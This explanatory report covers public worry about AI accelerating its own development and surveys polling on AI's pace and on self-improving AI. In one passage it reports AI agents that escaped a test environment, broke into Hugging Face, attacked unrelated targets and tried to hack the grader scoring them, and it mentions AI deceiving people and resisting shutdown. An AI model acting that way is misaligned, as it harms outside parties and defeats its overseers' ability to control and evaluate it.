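# Public worry that AI speeding up AI development could have unpredictable results

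## What the worry is about

AI companies now use AI systems for part of the work of building new ones. Many people worry that this will speed up progress and lead to results nobody can foresee. This acceleration worry is different from the fear of losing a job to a machine or being fooled by a faked voice on the phone. The reasoning behind it goes back at least to 1965. The worry became front-page news in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) broke into another company's systems during a test, and after the heads of several AI companies asked for slower development.

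### How people build an AI model

Models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude are huge sets of numbers, which computers adjust little by little until the output is good. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, compares this to growing something rather than designing it, because a computer produces a very complicated system by repeating one simple adjustment an enormous number of times.

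The adjusting happens in stages. In pretraining, the model takes in huge amounts of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, and a grader rewards successful attempts. All of this takes a lot of compute, the computing power companies use to train AI, run it or test ideas about it.

Most of the human work goes on around these training runs. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of data would make the model better at mathematics. Someone writes code to prepare the new mix, trains small models on the old mix and the new one, and checks that any difference between them isn't due to chance. If the idea works, engineers build it into the next large run and watch that run for crashes and odd behaviour. Then they test the finished model, and someone decides whether to release it. Eight researchers who spoke to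 the research group Epoch AI described their work in much the same way, as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result in which hypotheses come quickly but take a long time to implement.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Epoch AI's staff rated how far AI had automated each task. A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing, 3 means it does large parts of the task while a person makes the decisions and combines the results, and 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

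AI's share of the work is very uneven across those headings and is largest in building. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of the company's own agents by Epoch AI's categories and found growth in all of them between January and August, with marked increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Some OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance dropped during the year, and one team has stopped holding them.

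High-level planning, however, remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The agents also do better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported from OpenAI's November figures that the agents failed three quarters of complex jobs in inference code, the software that runs a finished model for users.

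### Four terms that people run together

*AI research automation* means AI systems doing some or all of the work that human AI researchers and engineers used to do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Most expected a gradual progression from tools that speed people up, to AI that handles parts of a project under human direction, to systems that run whole research cycles alone. OpenAI's account of its agents seems to fit the middle stage.

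In *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. Whether this has begun depends on how much help counts. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it is "starting to happen" across the industry. In the same month, OpenAI wrote of progress *toward* it and reserved "full RSI" for something it does not yet know how to reach safely. Amodei and OpenAI probably disagree less about the facts than their wording suggests.

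An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical run of recursive self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the last. Suppose each round doubles AI's ability by some measure. If every round takes twelve months, progress is fast, but there is no explosion. There is an explosion if the rounds take twelve months, then six, then three, and keep halving. Infinitely many such rounds would fit into two years, so something, such as a shortage of chips, must break the pattern before then. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a stronger definition, in which the process eventually sustains itself without human intervention.

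*Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The term refers to a level of ability, however it is reached. Human researchers might build such a system slowly with little help from AI, and an intelligence explosion might stall before producing one.

### Good's argument of 1965

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave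 human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

Some collections of quotations cut off the condition Good attached to that last claim. In the fuller version on the e-book service Bookmate, the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even so, Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

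The argument is weakest at the word "unquestionably." Even if a machine can design a better machine, the next one may not be much better or arrive sooner. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, and researchers now debate whether this is so, using equations and data.

Good also assumed more than the argument needs. His machine surpasses people at everything, whereas Field and colleagues place the critical milestone at AI that can do the work of today's AI researchers, which is a narrower skill. He also thought builders would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought. If Pachocki is right, they did not have to, because today's systems came from scaling up training, and there is still no description of their overall behaviour that people can fully understand. That makes Good's condition about control look harder to meet than it did in 1965.

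### What people may fear, and what they cannot foresee

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, described several different fears about AI to the Associated Press in an interview that appears in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). His biggest concern was job losses, including his own, and he pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. He then brought up *Terminator*, the film in which robots kill everybody, and added, "I don't know where it's going to land."

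The lost trucking job is a specific harm, a named bad effect with identifiable victims. Fraud, misinformation and the loss of skills are also specific harms. The killer robots are a final outcome, in which humanity loses control of AI or dies out. The worry about acceleration is about a process, AI speeding up AI development. Theusch's last remark comes close to this worry, but he gave no sign that he had that process in mind.

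People can hold these fears separately. An official might worry about acceleration because any rule she writes will be out of date before it takes effect, yet have no opinion about extinction. Someone else might expect catastrophe even from AI that humans built slowly and without AI's help. Amodei lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks, and gives acceleration as a separate reason for slowing down, because the work of preventing those risks needs time to catch up.

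People use the word "unpredictable" for at least three kinds of uncertainty. The first is about how fast AI will advance. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". The second is about what AI will be able to do. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments, whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Current methods also tend to improve easily measured skills faster than others, and as models pass humans on more of these skills, it gets harder to establish how capable they are.

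The worry is also about how models will behave. A model may not apply what it learned in training to new kinds of situations, and Pachocki admits that its makers can find it hard to be sure how it will act. The agents in the 2026 break-in followed their training not to manipulate people, but they took other actions that were plainly out of bounds.

Someone can be confident about one of these and unsure about another. Pachocki, for example, has a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, but is much less confident about what the resulting systems would do. People answering a poll question that uses the word "unpredictable" have to choose a meaning for themselves.

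### How the matter reached the public in 2026

In early June, Anthropic called for slowing or suspending AI development. In July, it emerged that OpenAI's models had escaped a closed environment during testing, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei said a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and also tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release.

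Late that month, the 1,171 employees published their statement, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Around the same time, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily.

Several warnings came within a week in September. On the 6th, OpenAI published its figures on how AI was speeding up its research, and Pachocki published his essay hoping for voluntary slowdowns. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) paired the two in its headline. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". On the 12th, Amodei published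 an essay that called for slowing down because of the acceleration since the summer and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed outside evaluators with permanent access to each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an attempt at global coordination, but he did not ask for a halt to training. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed on the need for a slower pace.

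President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On social media, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centers. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports these posts and the support Trump received from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also thinks the alarm is excessive.

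In the posts that ABC News quoted, Trump responded to fears about where AI might ultimately lead, but did not address Amodei's claim that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The news that week covered rogue agents, extinction, China and data centers, and people who answered polls later in the autumn may have had any of these in mind.

### How to read a poll

A pollster questions a sample, often one or two thousand adults, to infer what the whole population thinks. The accuracy of that inference depends a good deal on how the pollster finds those people. For a probability panel, the pollster draws names or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, so each adult has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up, often for small payments. Opt-in polls are cheaper and faster, but people who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable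 with AI than other adults, and some answer without reading the questions. Probability panels also have a weakness, because many of the people invited to join decline.

Weighting partly corrects for an unrepresentative sample. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, the pollster counts each of their answers twice and gives everyone else's slightly less weight. This works only for traits the pollster has measured, such as age or education.

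The margin of error measures the chance variation that comes from polling a sample. If a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, that is 3.1 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 250, such as the young people in the same poll, it doubles to 6.2. A comparison between two separate polls of 1,000 has a margin of about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be due to chance. Weighting usually widens these margins somewhat. The formula assumes random selection, which opt-in panels don't use, and it doesn't include errors caused by badly worded questions.

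Few poll questions on AI name the process that acceleration worry is about. A direct question mentions AI improving itself or speeding up AI development. A proxy question asks about something related, and the reader has to infer what the answers imply about that worry. The Associated Press-NORC poll behind Theusch's interview used a proxy, asking whether AI is developing too fast, and 64% of American adults said it is. Theusch could give that answer while thinking only of his truck, and a neighbour could give it because of a nearby data center.

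Direct questions have a different weakness, because some respondents will first encounter the idea in the question and may be reacting to a sentence they have just read. A forced choice, which makes respondents pick from stated options, adds to the problem if it omits "don't know", because people without an opinion have to produce one.

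## Polls on self-improving AI and on the pace of development

Pollsters often ask whether AI is developing too fast, but they rarely ask about AI improving itself. When they do, they mostly ask whether self-improvement should be banned.

### Banning AI that improves itself

In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults online for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 63% supported prohibiting AI that could recursively self-improve, compared with 75% for AI that could break out of its environment and 60% for AI that is smarter than humans.

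ControlAI's summary leaves out the wording of the question, which matters because few people use the phrase "recursively self-improve". Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, describes the target of the ban as AI systems that can "make themselves smarter or more powerful". Someone who read words like these may have pictured a single program rewriting itself. OpenAI's agents write code for the company's next model and monitor its training, which is less dramatic. A respondent could want to ban self-rewriting programs without objecting to this use of agents.

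ControlAI published poll results for ten measures, and the ban on self-improving AI had the second-lowest support. Support was 87% for a safety regime for AI development and 82% for legal liability for AI-related harms. Many respondents seem to have favored almost any restriction they were asked about. The summary doesn't separate those who opposed the ban on self-improvement from those who had no opinion. Support for this ban may have been lower because people minded self-improvement less than escape, or because they found it harder to imagine.

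A year later, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, ran a similar poll. On February 19 and 20, 2026, it asked 1,004 likely American voters from web panels how much they agreed that nobody should design AI systems able to "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction". *AI Principles* (2026) reports that 62% strongly agreed, 14% somewhat agreed, 18% were not sure, 2% somewhat disagreed and 4% strongly disagreed.

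This item combines four things, so it can't isolate opinion on any one of them. Support for a ban on self-improvement alone could be lower than 76%, even though the principle, read strictly, rules out a system that can do even one of the four. Some people may strongly agree because they are horrified by the thought of AI in charge of nuclear weapons, without forming any view about self-improvement. Others may be happy for AI to improve itself but agree because the rest of the sentence sounds right. The British poll asked about each item separately, and support for banning escape was 12 points higher than support for banning self-improvement. The American figure for all four combined is close to the British figure for escape. This is only a hint, because the two polls differ in country, year and wording, but it fits the idea that people answer a combined question according to its most frightening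 part.

The word "autonomously" also makes the answers harder to interpret. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide what to scale up, so a respondent could back the principle and see nothing wrong with AI research automation in its present form.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before reaching this item, respondents had chosen between six pairs of statements about AI and rated four other principles, all of which favored human control or caution. That could put people in the habit of agreeing. Their agreement still varied. 69% strongly agreed that powerful AI needs a mechanism for prompt shutdown, but only 45% strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The margin of error is 4.7 points, about what a simple random sample of 435 people would give. The pollster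 weighted the answers heavily, including by whether people had passed attention checks, and heavy weighting reduces precision.

Even a perfectly worded question about a ban would measure support for a policy rather than worry. People who have never used a technology give up nothing if it is banned, so they may support a ban as a precaution even if they worry little. Distrust of the companies may also be enough of a reason. Perrigo reports that only 9% of the Britons in the ControlAI poll trusted tech CEOs to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. Conversely, some people who are very worried about self-improving AI may oppose a ban because they think that no government could enforce it or that China would carry on regardless. Neither poll would detect their worry.

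### Self-improvement as a reason not to build advanced AI

An earlier survey for the Future of Life Institute came closer to measuring worry, because it asked people about self-improvement as a risk. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between September 29 and October 5, 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results. The survey asked about two kinds of system. "Expert-level AI" pursues complex goals independently and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it is roughly the same as superintelligence.

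Respondents saw a list of risks and rated each as a good or bad reason not to develop the technology. For expert-level AI, 59% called "systems improving without human permission" a good reason and 24% called it a bad one. For superhuman AI, 64% called "systems improving beyond human intervention" a good reason and 22% called it a bad one.

These are majorities, but respondents barely distinguished between the risks. All six risks of expert-level AI scored between 59% and 64%, with self-improvement at the bottom, and the six risks of superhuman AI scored between 61% and 66%. People may have been expressing a general unease about advanced AI whichever risk they were asked about. The answer "bad reason" is also ambiguous, because it could come from someone who doesn't believe in the risk or from someone who believes in it and thinks the benefits are worth it.

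Bryson Gillette also quizzed respondents on what AI can already do and divided them into three groups by score. Among the highest scorers, 75% called self-improvement a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of the lowest scorers. This gap may not mean that people worry more as they learn more, because the quiz probably measures suspicion of AI as well as knowledge. It included items on whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. The correct answer to both was that it already can, so anyone inclined to believe the worst about AI would have tended to get them right.

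Before answering the questions about superhuman AI, people read a description that included a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. They read that superhuman AI would be able to design better AI systems, and that, according to many AI researchers, the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, since the systems "could accelerate their own improvement". They also read that the matter is controversial and that proponents expect enormous benefits.

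Even after reading all this, most respondents did not expect expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette concludes that "few" people expect this, which may be a little strong, because about a third of respondents seem to have rated it very likely (42% of the highest quiz scorers, 31% of the middle group and 20% of the lowest scorers). About half of respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if developed without proper safeguards.

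In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the typical respondent expected a gap of about three years between the two, which is short for most technologies but much longer than weeks or months.

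Roughly twice as many people called self-improvement a good reason not to build superhuman AI as thought a quick jump to it very likely. These answers are consistent, because people can see a risk as a reason for caution without expecting it to happen. The 64% should therefore not be reported as the share of people who think an acceleration is coming.

A poll of readers of the Epoch Times, an American newspaper, found a much higher figure. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 73% believed advanced AI will produce other AI systems beyond direct human control. The survey item is unusual in covering AI that makes AI, but it doesn't mention speed. The respondents were also readers of one newspaper who chose to answer its survey, so the result can't be generalized to the public.

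### How many people think AI is moving too fast

There is far more data on the pace of AI, and most of it is consistent. In every 2026 poll in the table below, a majority of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and hardly anyone thought it was advancing too slowly.

The best recent figure comes from an AP-NORC Center poll in which 64% of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between September 24 and 28, 2026. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 points.

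YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) had reported a higher figure, 71%, from a poll for The Economist in early May. Three weeks later, YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) put it at 65%. Each poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to the full results for the first, of 1,549 adult citizens (YouGov, 2026), and the second, of 1,604 (YouGov, 2026). The margin for the difference is therefore about 5 points, so a fall of 6 looks just large enough to be real.

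The apparent fall during May in the share of respondents who said AI was developing too quickly probably comes from a change in the answer options, not in opinion. In the early May poll, the three answers (too fast, about right, too slow) added up to 100%, which suggests that respondents couldn't choose "not sure". In the poll at the end of the month, they added up to 88%. Among respondents who picked a pace in the second poll, 74% chose "too quickly", slightly more than in the first.

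The same adjustment makes other polls easier to compare. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a Blue Rose Research survey of 6,594 people (2026) both had a sizeable "not sure" group, while a Fox News poll of voters, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had almost none. The earliest figures, in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, come from 2023, when the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked about the pace of AI development.

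| Source | When people answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer | Too fast, among those who picked a pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* | 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| RealClearPolling (Fox News poll) | January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Blue Rose Research | March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
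| YouGov | May 9–11, 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1, 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| Labow (AP-NORC poll) | September 24–28, 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The last column divides the "too fast" share by the total of the three pace answers. This assumes that people who aren't sure would split like everyone else, which may be wrong, because some might choose "about right" as the least committal answer if pushed. The column is a rough correction, and small differences in it mean little.

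### Has the share risen since 2023?

Among respondents who picked a pace, the share rose by 5 points in the three years between the AIMS and AP-NORC polls. The overall figures, 49% and 64%, are 15 points apart because nearly a fifth of AIMS respondents chose the option to say they were uncertain, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a pace.

Pew's February 2026 poll is easier to compare with AIMS, because nearly the same share of respondents in each were not sure. From AIMS to Pew, the share answering "too fast" rose from 49% to 63%, and the share content with the pace fell from 30% to 19%. These changes are too large to be due to chance in national polls of the usual size. However, the wording differed slightly ("fine" in AIMS, "about right" in Pew), and the two organizations may have reached different kinds of people.

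The Fox News poll, taken in January 2026, a month before Pew's, makes the supposed rise since 2023 less certain. Among voters who picked a pace, the share saying "too fast" was the same as in AIMS in 2023, and 15 points lower than in Pew's poll, a gap as large as the supposed rise. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so the gap must come mostly from how the two pollsters worded their questions and found their respondents.

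The choice of starting point matters just as much. In another 2023 poll, which *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* also cites, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 72% of Americans preferred slowing down AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. That 72% and AP-NORC's 64% don't form a trend, because the AI Policy Institute asked what should happen and AP-NORC asked what is happening. Plotting both on a single line labelled "too fast" would hide this difference and could wrongly suggest that the public had become less worried.

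The share has probably risen, because the best-matched pair of polls shows a clear increase, but it is unclear by how much. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. It relies on two recurring YouGov surveys. One asks working Americans whether they worry about their own jobs being automated, and the other asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, so neither tracks opinion on the pace of AI development.

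The figure was no higher in September 2026 than in May, although the Hugging Face break-in and AI executives' calls for a slowdown had been in the news by the time AP-NORC began its interviews. It should have risen if worry about acceleration had spread quickly through the public and if the question about pace reflects that worry.

However, opinion may have moved in opposite directions within the overall figure. In early May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points. In the AP-NORC poll in late September, the gap was 22 points, and nearly all of the difference between the two polls was among Republicans. President Trump had spent part of September calling the alarm about AI a hoax. Perhaps some Republicans followed his lead while other people became more worried. The age pattern also reversed. In May, Americans aged 65 and over were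 the most likely to say "too fast" (79%, against 64% of those under 30), but Fortune reported more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older in the September poll. Different pollsters using different panels could produce both changes without anyone having changed their mind. If the same pollster repeated the May question, the results would show whether opinion had shifted.

### What "too fast" can mean

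People can answer "too fast" for reasons that have nothing to do with self-improvement, and the question about pace doesn't record those reasons.

Other answers from the same people put rough limits on some of the reasons. In the second YouGov poll, 22% agreed with AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and half disagreed. In the same poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. Even if everyone who agreed with Yudkowsky was in that group, at least 43% of the sample, or about two thirds of those who said "too quickly", gave that answer without accepting his claim.

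Worry about jobs doesn't fully explain the view that AI is moving too fast either. In the early May poll, 51% were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, and 71% said AI was moving too fast. At least 20% must therefore have said "too fast" without being even somewhat worried about those jobs. Younger adults worried more about jobs and older adults more about pace, which is not what one would expect if jobs were the main reason. But these results only show that worry about one's own household is not the full explanation. A retired person may be worried about the country's workers, and YouGov had found in February that about two thirds of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

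Other people who say "AI is moving too fast" may mean that companies are building data centers too fast. In the poll at the end of May, 60% opposed having a data center in their community, and 48% thought new data centers were bad for the country.

A pollster could make the same calculation for self-improvement by asking one more question of the same people who were asked about pace. This would give a lower limit on how many people think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to AI building AI.

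In the late-May poll, 65% of respondents agreed that AI will open up new ways of doing things that people cannot even imagine today. YouGov did not tell them that the statement came from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The statement is optimistic, but it implies that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, which is much of what worried people believe. The same share, 65%, said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 30% must have given both answers. People can look forward to results they cannot imagine, and some who do may still want them to arrive more slowly. Agreement that nobody can foresee the results is therefore a poor measure of worry unless the question also asks how people feel about it.

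In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, though some of them may have been pleased rather than worried. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

### Superintelligence as a proxy

Questions about superintelligence might seem a better proxy, because people imagine an intelligence explosion as one way it could arrive. At the end of September 2026, Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, defined as AI that outdoes people at almost any task, such as persuasion, strategy and scientific research. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

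The second number is probably more useful because it measures what people expect to happen, and losing control is part of what many people fear from an acceleration. But someone who imagines human engineers building such a system over forty years could give the same answers.

Opposition also depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. In the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until proven safe and controllable, but only 30% chose "never". In *AI Principles*, 69% agreed, strongly or somewhat, with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026 about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it. The bill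 also combines two measures, a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, so a voter who wanted only the pause might well have supported it.

The 64% in 2025 and the 58% in 2026 are not directly comparable, so the difference does not show that opinion softened. The 2025 figure includes everyone who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe, while the 2026 question was about companies building it. One poll also sampled adults and the other registered voters. Wording affects results even on more familiar subjects. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for AI oversight ranges from 59% to 78% depending on how the question is framed.

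Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* mentions earlier polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanted US policy to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. The word "quickly" brings this question closer to the worry about acceleration than any of the superintelligence questions above. But the question doesn't mention AI speeding up its own development, and the results don't show whether respondents objected to the speed or to superhuman AI itself. A second version without "quickly" would have helped to separate the two.

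### A question that would measure the worry itself

A clean measure of acceleration worry would have to name the process, ask about worry instead of policy, and leave out weapons, escape and extinction. It would come before any other question about AI in the survey. The wording could be as follows:

> AI companies use AI systems to help develop new AI. How worried are you, if at all, that this will speed up AI progress and lead to results nobody can foresee? Very worried, somewhat worried, not very worried, not at all worried, or don't know?

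Like the bundled items criticized above, this item combines two ideas, speed and unforeseeable results. But here speed is supposed to lead to the unforeseeable results, whereas the Future of Life Institute's item lists four separate abilities, any of which could be a person's reason for agreeing. Someone who expects faster progress with perfectly foreseeable results doesn't have this worry and should be able to say so. Some respondents will still miss the connection and react to whichever half bothers them.

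To find out how much this matters, the pollster could put the question above to a random half of the sample and a shorter one to the other half:

> How worried are you, if at all, that progress in AI will lead to results nobody can foresee?

Both groups would get the same answer options. If 60% of the first group and 59% of the second were at least somewhat worried, then mentioning AI's part in building AI would have added almost no worry, and the 60% would mostly reflect a general fear of where AI is going. If the figures were 60% and 45%, AI's part in building AI would itself be worrying people. The pollster would need about 2,100 people in each group to detect a difference as small as 3 points.

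Both groups would then answer two more questions. The first would be how much they had heard, before that day, about companies using AI to develop new AI. This would help separate people who were already worried from those who became worried because of the questionnaire, though some respondents will claim to have heard of things they haven't. The second would be whether they expect the practice to make AI advance faster, slow it down or make no real difference. This question is worth including because many people in the 2025 survey called self-improvement a good reason not to build superhuman AI, while far fewer thought a rapid jump to it very likely.

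Finally, the pollster could ask worried respondents, in an open text box, what results they have in mind. Some may name a specific harm, such as losing their job. An answer like "I don't know, and that's the problem" may be the closest a poll can get to measuring acceleration worry.

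## How this worry compares with worry about specific harms

When Americans choose from a list of things that might go wrong with AI, more of them pick job loss than AI escaping human control. Pollsters seldom include AI speeding up AI development, so it's harder to say where that worry would rank. The comparison has to rest on related items, such as AI "going rogue", and on what people write or say without a list.

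### Choosing from a list

For the Anthropic Public Record, a survey about hopes and fears for AI, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. Respondents selected which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were about each. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (relying on AI so much that people can no longer think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation. Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common worries.

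Anthropic names seven of the 20 harms in its write-up, and AI speeding up AI development isn't one of the seven. The closest is AI "going rogue", which fewer people worried about than criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. The two are only loosely related, because a model can go rogue even if humans built it slowly, and automated AI research could move very fast while every model did what its makers wanted.

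Anthropic gives no percentage for "going rogue", but its other figures imply that between 25% and 50% of people worried about it. Every harm worried at least a quarter of people, and for every harm except the top three, most people said they weren't worried. If acceleration was among the 13 harms that Anthropic doesn't name, the same range applies to it, and it came at least 14 points behind job loss.

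Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so a harm that mildly bothers 60% of people would rank above one that terrifies 40%. A stricter threshold might change the order. Anthropic also chose what went on the list, and it has an interest in the answers because it sells AI and has proposed its own AI rules.

Anthropic points out that the most common fears all have a precedent in an older technology. Machines have replaced workers, smartphones have made people dependent, and social media has spread falsehoods. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies has watched a technology speed up its own development. But people can worry about a harm they haven't suffered. Only about a fifth of those who worried about cognitive dependency said it would disrupt their lives significantly if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry about it.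 Perhaps people worry about a harm when they can picture how it would happen, as anyone with a smartphone can with dependency.

Anthropic also asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, and let people choose three answers. Of the respondents, 47% chose making AI companies legally liable for harm, 44% chose putting safety before growth, 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% chose slowing AI development for safety. Someone whose main worry was acceleration would probably have chosen a slowdown, so 27% is a rough estimate of how many people saw speed as central to the problem in late 2025. Some of them, though, may have wanted a slowdown for reasons unrelated to AI building AI.

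### Misuse, rogue agents and human survival

By September 2026, the public had heard about the Hugging Face break-in and the calls for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The words "could potentially" make the statement easy to agree with, because a person can be concerned about an outcome they think unlikely.

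Quinnipiac then asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those asked, 52% chose humans, 33% chose agents, and 12% had no opinion. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to hurt others. The answers show which worry more people rank first, but the other worry could still be strong, because someone badly frightened of both had to pick one. When CBS News asked about AI models acting on their own to harm people, without comparing this to misuse, most Americans said they worried about it.

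A person who worries about acceleration could reasonably choose either answer to Quinnipiac's question, though neither captures that worry. If AI speeds up AI development, criminals will get more capable tools sooner, and companies will have less time to learn how their agents behave before the next ones arrive.

The same problem affects job loss. Truck drivers who expect self-driving trucks to spread over forty years can retire or retrain, but if the change takes three years, many will lose their income. Some people who told Anthropic they worried about jobs may also have been worried about speed, but a list of separate harms would not show that.

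Quinnipiac also offered four options for what AI companies in the United States should do about the pace of development. Of the respondents, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The other 23% chose one of the remaining two options or didn't answer. Slowing down was also more popular than stopping in CBS News' poll.

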